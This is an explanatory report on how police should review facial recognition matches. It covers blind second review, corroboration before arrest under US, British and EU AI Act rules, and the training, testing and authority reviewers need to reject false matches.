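All three agencies used a seven-point scale, from −3 (strongest support for different people) to +3 (strongest support for the same person), with 0 for "inconclusive". Police can use a simpler scale, but reviewers need a way to report that the picture is inconclusive. Otherwise, a reviewer who can't rule out a candidate may feel obliged to pass the match on to investigators.

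A match that a reviewer marks "inconclusive" should not go to investigators, even with a warning. An officer who hears that a man "could not be excluded" still has his name, and the warning may get lost as the case moves on. Reviewers could avoid many errors by choosing "inconclusive" when they are unsure, since *Confidence judgments are associated with face identification accuracy* reports that more confident judgments tend to be more accurate. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when the image is bad, so the image check has to come first. Reviewers may also overuse "inconclusive" to avoid responsibility, and police would then lose leads.

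### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

In blind verification, a qualified colleague repeats the comparison without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. The AI Act's two-person check requires separate confirmations but does not expressly require the second reviewer to be blind to the first's conclusion.

Good evidence supports involving a second person. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students judge pairs of faces alone and then discuss new pairs with a partner. In the harder of two tests, partners working together were right 86.7% of the time, while the better partner had scored 80.6% alone. But discussion can also spread mistakes, because people may give in to a partner. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that combining judgments people make separately also improves accuracy.

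Curley and colleagues tested how knowing someone else's answer affects people's judgements. Their 195 volunteers watched short CCTV-style videos and judged from memory whether a photograph showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, they read that a super-recogniser had said "match" or "no match". These statements were right half the time. The percentages in the table are calculated from the average scores.

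| What volunteers read | Accepted the wrong man | Accepted the right man |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 24.5% | 83.5% |
| Nothing from a super-recogniser | 21.3% | 82.3% |
| "No match" | 16.6% | 75.5% |

"No match" made people significantly more reluctant to accept either man. "Match" had little effect, and the rise in wrong acceptances from 21.3% to 24.5% was not statistically significant. Police reviewers who are not blind will usually know that a colleague said "match", the answer that had little effect, and they can look at both pictures at once. The result is therefore weaker support for blind review than it first appears. However, Howard and colleagues found more wrong acceptances with "same" labels than with "different" ones when people believed the labels came from a person.

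A second reviewer who receives only matches that the first accepted can infer the first reviewer's decision. To keep the second review blind, police would need to mix in some rejected matches, or faces they know don't match.

### How much protection two reviewers give

Suppose that police pass on a match only if both reviewers accept it. If each accepts a share *p* of matches, and the correlation between their decisions is *r*, the share that both accept is:

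*p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 21% of the highest-scoring false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such reviewers' decisions had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept 12.7% of the false matches (0.21² + 0.5 × 0.21 × 0.79). The last column of the table is the rate at which both accept true matches divided by the rate at which both accept false ones. When both reviewers accept a match, the odds that it is right are multiplied by this number.

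| | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% | 3.2 |
| Two, independent errors | 4.4% | 45% | 10.2 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12.7% | 56% | 4.4 |
| Two, always agreeing | 21% | 67% | 3.2 |

Independent reviewers would stop almost four fifths of the false matches that a single reviewer lets through, but they would also reject a third of the true matches that a single reviewer would accept. Trained reviewers with easier pictures would probably reject fewer true matches, because the true pairs in that experiment were difficult.

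Two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because both look at the same faces. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75 of 100 false matches look wrong to nearly everyone, so each reviewer accepts only 4% of them. The other 25 are such close lookalikes that each reviewer accepts 72%. Each reviewer's average is still 21%, but both would accept about 13 of the 100, nearly all of them close lookalikes. The correlation between their errors would be about 0.52. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second removes its influence, but both can still mistake the same lookalikes for true matches.

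A third reviewer could recover some of the lost leads. If police sent investigators every match that at least two of three independent reviewers accepted, they would keep 75% of true matches and let through 11% of false ones. Both figures are better than a single reviewer's. But with the invented mix of easy and hard faces, the majority would accept 20.6% of false matches, almost as many as a single reviewer would. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* explains that pooling answers helps only if most people get the item right. Pooling helped most with pairs that about 70% of people judged correctly. For close lookalikes, it is safer for police to require all the reviewers to agree, and safer still to look for other evidence.

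Reviewers who disagree can discuss the images once both have recorded an answer. Dowsett and Burton describe earlier experiments with simple visual patterns in which partners who discussed their disagreements this way made better joint decisions than either made alone. The record should include the original answers, because without them nobody can tell whether discussion corrects errors or merely produces agreement.

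### Keep a record of both judgments

A useful log would contain the probe image, the first description of it, the candidate list, both reviewers' conclusions and reasons, and any change made after they saw the scores. It should include rejected matches as well as accepted ones. NIST, the US standards agency, has included a guide to the minimum documentation of facial comparisons in its register of forensic standards since February 2024. It added a revised list of facial features to compare in August 2026.

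Police Scotland deletes the probe image within 48 hours of an unsuccessful search, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. This protects the privacy of the people pictured, but nobody can later check whether a reviewer wrongly rejected a match. Keeping a small, secure sample of these images for audits would be a reasonable compromise. When the Commissioner reported in 2025, Police Scotland was not auditing its facial searches.

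### What British police prescribe

In England and Wales, the investigating officer makes a second comparison of every match the operator accepts. This check is not blind, because the officer knows that the operator accepted the match and knows about the case. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, reports that after tests revealed bias in the algorithm, the authorities reissued the existing guidance and reminded users of the manual checks. The guide does not mention hiding scores or describing the probe first.

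Police Scotland's arrangements were looser in early 2025. An intelligence specialist, the lead investigator or both were supposed to assess each result, so one person could be enough. The force had 320 people who could run searches but no specific policy for them, and the Commissioner recommended that it write one.

Either system could add a blind second review by having another trained operator compare the images before the investigating officer sees the match. This need not take much staff time where there are few leads. If two people each spent half a day on each of Police Scotland's 57 leads from 2023–24, the work would total 57 working days. Forces with more leads would need more staff, or would have to reserve the full procedure for cases in which they might arrest someone.

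## What must be established between a match and an arrest

Even two careful reviewers can establish only that a suspect looks like the person in the probe image. Before an arrest, police still need other evidence connecting the suspect to the crime, and they need to check whether he could have committed it. Many police policies reduce this to calling a match an "investigative lead only". Outside the AI Act, the more exact rules come mainly from American states, cities and courts.

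### Why "investigative lead only" does little

The police department in Orlando, Florida, treats a search result as an investigative lead, not as probable cause for an arrest. In its policy, the department also tells officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination and not solely the results", but an officer could meet that condition by looking at the two photographs and agreeing with the software.

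Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns on criminal justice, describes what happened there to Beau Burgess, whom police suspected of fraud and theft at a hotel. Officers had found him with a facial recognition search that relied on a decades-old mugshot. They put him in a photo lineup, a hotel employee picked him, and police in another county arrested him. Burgess produced a timecard showing he had been at work 70 miles away, and the prosecutor eventually dropped the case. The department at first denied having used facial recognition.

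The phrase means that a match is not enough, but it doesn't specify what would be. Officers may also face few consequences for breaking the rule. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges, a limit that seems designed to stop a wrongly arrested person from relying on the policy in a lawsuit.

Some officers acknowledge the need for corroboration only after an arrest. In January 2026, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that he should never have arrested Jason Killinger, because an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and he had none. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the testimony from Killinger's complaint.

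### From the match to the decision

A workable procedure starts with how the investigating officer records the match. "Identified by facial recognition" is a poor entry because the next reader, perhaps in another department, may take the identification as settled. A better entry would be "The software returned this man as a possible match, two reviewers accepted the likeness, and nothing else yet links him to the robbery."

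The officer should then look for facts that would exclude the suspect before looking for facts that support the match. Many facts about an innocent man will fit a robbery. He may live in the right city, own a dark jacket and have no alibi for a Tuesday evening. One solid contrary fact can rule him out, and police can often find it in their own records. He may have been in prison on the day of the robbery, or be much taller than the man in the full recording.

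Inquiries with an employer or a bank come next, since they can damage the suspect's reputation. If there is little risk that he will flee or destroy evidence, the officer can also ask him where he was and check the answer. In England and Wales, a statutory code requires investigators to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards him, but it does not require them to finish before making an arrest.

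If nothing excludes the suspect, the officer still needs corroboration. A practical test is to set aside the match, any witness who picked out his face and every opinion about the likeness, and see what evidence still links him to the crime. That evidence need not justify an arrest by itself, because a well-reviewed match also has some weight.

A criminal record usually does little to distinguish the suspect from the other matches when the gallery consists of custody photographs, because everyone on the candidate list has been in police custody.

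A second piece of software may not help either. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) warns against letting AI create the justification for police action, citing a US Border Patrol programme that flags vehicles as suspicious because of their driving patterns. A number-plate camera's record of the suspect's car outside the shop during the robbery would be corroboration, provided the camera read the plate correctly, but a flag for suspicious driving would not, because it has no connection with the robbery.

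A supervisor from outside the investigation should then decide whether the evidence justifies an arrest. Unlike the sergeant in Robert Williams's case, this person should have investigative experience. The supervisor needs the images, the recording and a list of the checks that officers made or skipped. He or she should write down what links the suspect to the crime apart from the suspect's face. This review matters particularly in Britain, where officers make most arrests without a warrant, so no judge considers the grounds beforehand.

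### What judges and defendants need to know

When police do ask for a warrant, they have to tell the judge how they found the suspect. In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio case about a search warrant, a detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where agencies share intelligence. The identification came from a facial recognition search that had returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief supporting the defendant from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

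The trial judge quashed the warrant. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, an appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025 because the judge had not decided whether the detective made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the application, would have established probable cause. The trial judge quashed the warrant again in January 2026. Police who hide a search can therefore lose the evidence they obtain with the warrant.

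Officers may also have to pay damages. Qualified immunity is an American doctrine that protects officials from damages claims unless they violated a clearly established right. In December 2026 a federal appeals court denied it to an officer in Kent, Washington, who had left information out of a warrant affidavit, according to Law Officer's *9th Circuit Denies Qualified Immunity to Kent Officer Over Warrant Affidavit Omissions* (2026). The case did not involve facial recognition, and the decision is not a precedent.

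A judge deciding on an arrest warrant should at least learn that software proposed the suspect, how good the probe image was, how many other candidates the software returned and whether any reviewer disagreed. The application should also list contrary evidence and unfinished checks. The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* acknowledges that judges often have little time for such applications, so these facts belong at the beginning, not in an attachment.

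The defence needs the search record, including the rest of the candidate list, because one of the other people on it may be the offender. But defence lawyers cannot ask for a record they don't know about. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police can attribute an identification in their report to a review of footage and "subsequent investigation" without mentioning AI. The lawyer then sees the evidence that police found later, such as stolen property, but not how they came to suspect the defendant.

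American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, the state's justice department, police should keep records of all facial recognition examinations in line with that duty. The records protect a defendant only if the detective tells the prosecutor about them.

### The Kentucky decision

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether a match alone can justify an arrest. Florence detective Ryan Kilmer had suspected Alain Vizcay Osorio of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, Florence police policy treated facial recognition only as a source of leads. The Washington Post had earlier found that the same department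 made four arrests without independent corroboration.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio. Kilmer argued that any misconduct did not violate clearly established law, but the judge denied him qualified immunity at this stage.

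The judge was ruling on an early request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and nobody has yet proved that he relied on the match alone. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and this one leaves open how much corroboration an officer needs.

An earlier case suggests that little may need to be established between a match and an arrest. In August 2025 another federal judge, Judith Levy, dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who had prepared her arrest warrant. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of any exculpatory evidence.

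The two rulings are compatible because Osorio alleges that police had only a match, whereas police in Woodruff's case also had a witness who picked her from a lineup. But a lineup that follows a false match can easily repeat the software's mistake, and the witness's choice may still be enough to make the arrest constitutional, so preventing such arrests requires a stricter rule.

### Indiana, Detroit, Maryland and Britain

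Under *Use of facial recognition technology*, a section of the Indiana Code's chapter on eyewitness identification, police who used the technology to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup without "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology". An act establishing a lineup procedure took effect in July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

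The phrase "other evidence" is ambiguous. If an officer looks at the CCTV still and thinks he recognises the suspect from an earlier arrest, a prosecutor could call that other evidence, although it is one more opinion about the same face. Two Florida bills would have required a basis "independent of the use of facial recognition technology", which is stricter but might still allow the officer's opinion if he had formed it before the search. Neither bill got a hearing in 2026. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

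Detroit has the strictest of these rules. Under its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. Courts can enforce the settlement, but it binds only Detroit's police.

Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, concentrates on what police can present to a court. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification, and police also need independently obtained evidence. Prosecutors must disclose the use of facial recognition to the defence. The law also restricts searches to a list of serious crimes. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a survey of American state laws, classifies probable cause requirements separately from limits to serious or violent crimes. Such limits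 reduce the number of searches but do not make any particular match safer to act on.

The British instruction to treat results as intelligence is only policy. The law requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, as it does for any other arrest, and does not specify what an officer must add to a match.

| | Lineup after a match alone | Arrest on a match alone | Arrest on a match and a later witness pick |
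|---|---|---|---|
| **Indiana** | Forbidden | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| **Detroit** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Maryland** | No specific rule | Forbidden | Unclear |
| **Britain** | No specific rule | Against policy | Depends on ordinary arrest law |
| **US Constitution** | Not decided in either case | Forbidden, according to the Kentucky judge | Lawsuit failed in Woodruff's case |
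| **EU AI Act** (retrospective searches, from December 2027 at the earliest) | No specific rule | Forbidden | Probably allowed |

### A match, a witness and a payroll record

Suppose a search after a shop robbery returns a photo of a warehouse worker. Two reviewers accept the match, and the shop assistant picks him from a lineup. His employer's payroll system shows he clocked in 60 kilometres away half an hour before the robbery and clocked out four hours later. Police have no other evidence about him.

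Detroit's rule would stop the arrest, whether or not police knew about the payroll record. Indiana's would stop the lineup, leaving police with only the match, which was not enough for the Kentucky judge. In Maryland, much would depend on whether a court considered the witness's choice independently obtained, given that police showed her the man because of the match. The AI Act would probably not help him, because a witness's choice is not the system's "output", so the arrest would no longer be based "solely" on that output.

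The payroll record could stop the arrest under the weaker rules too, but only if police have it. An officer who has seen it and leaves it out of a warrant application risks losing the warrant, as in *Tolbert*, and may face a lawsuit. An officer who never asked the employer is legally safer, since Woodruff's lawsuit failed partly because the officer did not know of any contrary evidence. Rules that punish only concealment therefore give police a reason not to look. A duty to search before the arrest for facts that could rule the suspect out would remove that reason, but none of the American rules in the table includes one.

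The record would also change the probabilities a great deal. Start with even odds that the man is the robber. In the Notre Dame experiment with the largest gallery, a witness's choice multiplied the odds by about 2.7. Now suppose, with invented figures, that the payroll system would show him at work in 2% of cases if he were the robber, because a colleague might clock in for him, and in 50% of cases if he were innocent. The record multiplies the odds by 0.02 ÷ 0.50, or 0.04:

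*1 × 2.7 × 0.04 = 0.108*

That is a probability of about 10%. It would be lower still if the shift manager remembered working with him that evening. But if phone records placed him beside the shop, police would have good reason to suspect that someone else had used his card, and could have grounds to arrest him despite the payroll record. The warrant application should include both the payroll and phone records.

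### When a suspect may escape

Waiting is riskier if the robber had a gun and the suspect has just bought a plane ticket, but the danger doesn't make the match any more likely to be right. In the United States, an emergency can excuse police from getting a warrant, but they still need probable cause. The AI Act's ban on arresting someone on a match alone has no exception for urgent cases.

Officers can still move quickly. A call to the warehouse takes a few minutes, and a force can keep a second reviewer and a supervisor on call. Meanwhile, police can protect likely victims, watch the suspect's home or ask him for a voluntary interview. In the EU, even watching him may need further grounds, because the Article 29 Working Party counts increased surveillance as an adverse legal effect.

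A brief compulsory stop is the next step up. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a past felony, which is a lower standard than probable cause. A match from a clear image, confirmed by two independent reviewers, might meet that standard, but a match between a blurred still and one candidate from a gallery of millions should not. In the EU, a compulsory stop based only on a match probably falls under the AI Act's ban, so officers would need another fact, such as evidence that the suspect's car was near the shop.

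During the stop, officers should try to rule the man out. They can compare his height, build and tattoos with the recording, ask where he was and ring his employer. His resemblance to the robber in person adds little, because they stopped him for that resemblance. The officers sent to find him should also know that the identification is unconfirmed, because they may draw their weapons on an innocent warehouse worker if they believe he is a known armed robber. If the checks turn up nothing that links him to the robbery, they have to let him go, even though the man they release will occasionally be the robber.

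## The competence and authority officers need to reject a match

Evidence against a match protects a suspect only if an officer understands its importance and is free to act on it. The AI Act will require police to have matches checked by competent people with authority, but it sets no test for competence or authority. Attending a course is weak evidence of competence, because short courses have not reliably made people better at comparing faces.

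### What the Act requires

Under Article 14(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

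The provider has to do this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". In a CCTV search, the power to override the output matters most. A stop button is of little use once the software has returned a candidate list, though it could end a live deployment that keeps producing false alerts. Officers also need to interpret the output correctly, because one who mistakes a similarity score for a probability may see no reason to override it.

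Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires police, as users of the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not specify hours of training, a pass mark or a rank, and Article 26(3) leaves police free to organise their own staff.

Both articles are among the rules postponed to December 2027 or later. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies but demands less. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level in any individual. According to the regulation's recitals, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. That is a weak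 reason to relax the duty for police forces, which can arrest people based on what their staff believe about a match.

### Why awareness of automation bias is not enough

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but they doubt it will achieve much as it stands.

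Article 14(4) expressly addresses only the provider, who controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But people also rely too much on software because they are tired, overworked or poorly trained, or because of how their employer holds them accountable, and police control most of these causes. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the training and support police must give their staff include making them aware of automation bias. This reading is sensible but not explicit in the text, and no court can apply it to police until the articles take effect.

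Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's study still did worse with wrong labels after the researchers told them to ignore the labels, so a warning on a login screen is unlikely to change much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that providers should therefore have to show that their measures work.

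That would be difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not prove that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine how the work was organised and the time stamps on decisions. If a reviewer had approved 40 matches in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that anyone had compared the faces.

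Another difficulty they raise is that people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been, for instance when software selects candidates for a job interview. This is less of a problem in face comparison, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't. Police can therefore write tests with known answers, and could use them to measure automation bias more directly than most other users of high-risk AI can.

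Measures against automation bias can also go too far and make people reject good advice. The Act does not mention this opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred occasional human mistakes to a shift of power to machines. There is a good case for that preference in police work, because wrongly accepting a match can deprive an innocent person of their liberty. Wrongly rejecting one usually means losing a lead, though that can also harm victims of crime.

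### Who is good at comparing faces

Some people are much better than others at comparing faces. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018) reports a difficult test on which forensic examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers all did better than fingerprint examiners and students. Skill at comparing fingerprints is evidently no substitute for skill at comparing faces. But individual scores varied widely, so a job title does not guarantee accuracy.

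A later test with pairs of pictures showing both face and body produced a similar order. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers scored 97%, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. The difference between the two expert groups was not statistically significant, and the test included only seven super-recognisers.

*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale and agreed with one another more often, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. An investigating officer who receives a "certain" match should therefore find out who made the judgment and how often that person is right when certain.

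The best evidence from police comes from Berlin. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, invited volunteers from a force of about 18,000 and analysed the 270 who completed three laboratory tests and five tests made from real police material. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory outperformed the others on all five police tests, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations. But the laboratory tests were not sensitive enough to identify talented individuals reliably, so a force that selected its reviewers by these tests alone would probably miss some of the officers who are best at recognising faces.

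Ramon and Vowels also criticise the 2018 study for counting people as super-recognisers if they had scored above average on any test in the field. They point out that hardly anyone has studied how super-recognisers perform with an algorithm's help. Super-recognisers may notice a false match more easily, but their talent does not show that they would resist the software's suggestion.

### What training courses achieve

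Police usually try to make officers competent through training. Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed the materials of eleven courses in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019). Nine of the courses came from government agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States. Most took a single day. All taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but fewer than half stated that identifying unfamiliar faces is difficult.

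The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses and compared them with control groups.

| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 Australian government staff | None on any of three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests with good photographs, none on a test resembling casework |

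The casework test paired a clear picture, such as a mugshot, with a poor one, such as a CCTV still. After three days of training, the police group got 72% right. The control group, students who had taken training already known to be ineffective, got 71%. Poor pictures may contain too little detail for feature-by-feature comparison to help, but these are the pictures police often have.

The half-day course failed, but 93% of trainees believed afterwards that they had become more accurate, compared with 31% of a control group who had taken a course in conflict resolution. A course like this could worsen automation bias by making reviewers more confident when they agree with the software but no better at spotting its errors.

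People may still be able to learn the skill. Edakoth and colleagues cite research that found that telling beginners to concentrate on particular features can improve their accuracy. Forensic examiners train for much longer than three days, and senior colleagues check their work and tell them about mistakes. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) attributes their proficiency to rigorous training and experience rather than innate ability alone. Towler and colleagues consider that possible, but point out that people who are already talented or motivated may choose the job. Researchers would have to follow the same recruits for years to separate these explanations.

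Experience without feedback seems to do little to improve accuracy. In the earlier studies that Towler and colleagues describe, reviewers who had been in the job longer were no more accurate. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, recommends practice with feedback on detecting both forged documents and people using someone else's document. Police reviewers need the same kind of practice.

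### How accurate a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still be useful. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) used existing ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had each judged 84 pairs of faces. They averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's similarity scores.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1. The algorithm scored 0.947. Averaging a person's ratings with the algorithm's tended to help when the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the algorithm's, so even someone with an AUC of 0.855 could improve the result. Most people with lower AUCs made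 it worse.

This suggests counting a reviewer as competent if combining their judgments with the software's produces fewer mistakes than the software alone. But police cannot simply adopt 0.092 as a pass mark, because it depends on the algorithm and the pictures. The study also used a formula to combine the judgments, whereas a police reviewer can override the software completely. In addition, the software's accuracy on ordinary pairs overstates how well it can tell an offender from the lookalikes in a large gallery. Police would have to set the minimum using false matches from searches like their own.

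### Weighing the match against other evidence

An investigating officer who is poor at comparing faces can still reject a false match, because the decision depends on the rest of the evidence. The officer first needs to know how often matches from similar searches are right. If 40 of the last 100 turned out to be wrong, the officer should start from a 60% chance that a new match is right, however alike the faces look. Few officers could do this today, because their forces do not keep the figures.

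The officer also needs to know what the reviewers could see. *Forensic Facial Comparison* acknowledges that researchers have yet to establish how much facial detail a picture can lose before comparison fails, so no manual can supply a reliable cut-off. But an officer can ask whether the ears, hairline and facial marks were visible, and treat the match as weak if the reviewers relied on a general impression.

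Finally, the officer has to recognise when other evidence merely repeats the match. A witness who picks out the suspect may be responding to the same facial resemblance that produced the match, whereas a phone record does not depend on the suspect's face.

Suppose that two reviewers have accepted a match after a shop robbery and that, given the picture and the gallery, the odds that the suspect is the robber are even. His phone company's records then place his phone 60 kilometres away at the time. If he was carrying the phone, such a record is 50 times likelier if he is innocent than if he is the robber. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 50:

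*probability that he is the robber = 1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%*

An officer who still wanted to arrest the suspect would need a good reason to distrust the record, such as evidence that someone else had the phone. If the officer learns that the suspect's brother carried it all evening, the record shows where the brother was and almost nothing about the suspect, so the probability returns to about 50%.

More often, the officer will not know who had it. Let *s* be the chance that someone else did, and assume for simplicity that this chance is the same whether or not the suspect is guilty, and that the phone's location would then be unrelated to his guilt. The record multiplies the odds that he is the robber by:

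*s + (1 − s) ÷ 50*

If there is a 20% chance that someone else had the phone, the multiplier is 0.2 + 0.016, or 0.216. The record is then less than five times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty, and the probability that he is the robber is 18%. A modest doubt about who carried the phone therefore removes most of the record's value as evidence. The record is even weaker if robbers often send their phones elsewhere to create an alibi.

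The match deserves the same scrutiny. The even odds were an assumption, and could be far too high if the still is blurred or the gallery is large. The table gives the probability that the suspect is the robber after the officer considers the phone record.

| Probability after the match alone | He certainly had the phone | 20% chance someone else had it | Someone else certainly had it |
|---|---|---|---|
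| 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 50% |
| 90% | 15% | 66% | 90% |

The same phone record can practically clear the man or leave him the likely robber, depending on how reliable the record and the match are. These figures are invented, and an officer does not need to calculate them in a real case, but does need to ask what could have gone wrong with each source. For the phone, the officer should find out who normally uses it, whether anyone spoke to the suspect on it that evening, and how precisely the records locate it. For the match, the officer should read the reviewers' notes, look at the still and find out who else was on the candidate list.

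An officer showing automation bias would question only the phone evidence, not the match. A brother could have borrowed the phone, and an officer who wants the match to be right can stop there. But a false match is at least as easy to explain, because a gallery of millions can contain a lookalike.

### The authority to say no

An officer may realise that a match is probably wrong but still accept it because the queue is long or the detective who wants the match is a superior. Curley and colleagues suggest that pressure to solve cases could bias even super-recognisers, and they knew of no earlier research on how such influences affect experts in face recognition. The Act's requirement of "authority" therefore needs practical rules to support it, although the case for those rules rests more on common sense than on experiments.

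Officers first need enough time to examine a match. Edakoth and colleagues note that many organisations do not give staff enough time for a full comparison of features, and volunteers who had less time relied more on the software. The review form can also discourage rejection. If approving a match takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. Police could remove this incentive by requiring a written explanation for either decision.

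A rejection should stop police from using the match, regardless of the reviewer's rank. A senior officer who disagrees could ask for one new blind review, but should not be able to keep asking until someone accepts. If each reviewer had a 21% chance of accepting a false match and their errors were independent, asking up to three reviewers in turn would raise the chance that one accepted it to 51% (1 − 0.79³).

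Officers also need protection from unfair blame. If an officer drops a suspect who then robs another shop, the file shows who made the decision, whereas the blame for pursuing a false match may fall partly on the software, the reviewers and whoever approved the arrest. An officer worried about criticism may feel safer accepting the match. Supervisors should judge either decision by what the officer knew and recorded at the time, not by how the case ended. This would not excuse an officer who ignored an alibi in the file.

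Reviewers should work without the case file to avoid bias, but the investigating officer needs all of it, along with the candidate list and the reviewers' reasons. A report that contains only the words "match confirmed" gives the officer no reasoning to question. The officer must also be able to stop an arrest that colleagues are already on their way to make, which requires someone to call at night and the power to withdraw an alert sent to other forces.

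### A standard that police could test

A force could test its reviewers regularly instead of accepting a list of courses they have taken. The test should include false matches produced by facial recognition software. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests that included similar-looking strangers, whom researchers chose using facial recognition, and pictures of the same person taken years apart. Police could make their own test by taking a picture of someone whose identity is certain, removing all of that person's photographs from a copy of the gallery and running a search with the picture. Everyone the software returned would be a false match. The test should also include true matches and some stills so poor that the right answer is "inconclusive".

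It has to be long enough to say something about an individual. Suppose a reviewer rejects every one of *n* false matches. The highest error rate *p* that remains reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Each version of Towler and colleagues' casework test has 12 false matches. Someone who rejects all 12 could still have an underlying rate of accepting false matches as high as 22%, the upper 95% confidence limit. With a perfect score on 60 false matches, which a force could spread over a year, that limit falls to about 5%.

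The same test could measure automation bias. Reviewers would judge half of the matches with the software's usual scores and ranking and half without, and the half shown with them would vary between reviewers. If reviewers accepted more false matches when they saw the scores and ranking, the force would know that its display was misleading them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement this way might be the "gold standard", though they expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Such testing should cost less for face comparison than for most uses, because the correct answers are known.

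A force could put some test cases into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewer, as long as nobody could send them on to investigators. Reviewers would learn the correct answer soon afterwards, feedback that real cases rarely provide. The force would also see how reviewers perform on a normal working day rather than in an exam.

For real cases, reviewers and investigating officers should record their reasons for every acceptance and every override. Monitoring should cover wrong overrides as well as wrong acceptances. Phillips and colleagues point out that people sometimes overrule correct decisions by software even when they know it is generally more accurate than they are. Departing from the software's ranking also does not prove that a reviewer was careful. According to Argueta and colleagues, the examiner in the Robert Williams case chose the man the algorithm had ranked ninth.

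Invented results for two reviewers, each tested on 100 true and 100 false matches, show why both errors matter.

| | Wrong acceptances | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 20 | 10 | 170 of 200 |
| **Reviewer B** | 5 | 40 | 155 of 200 |

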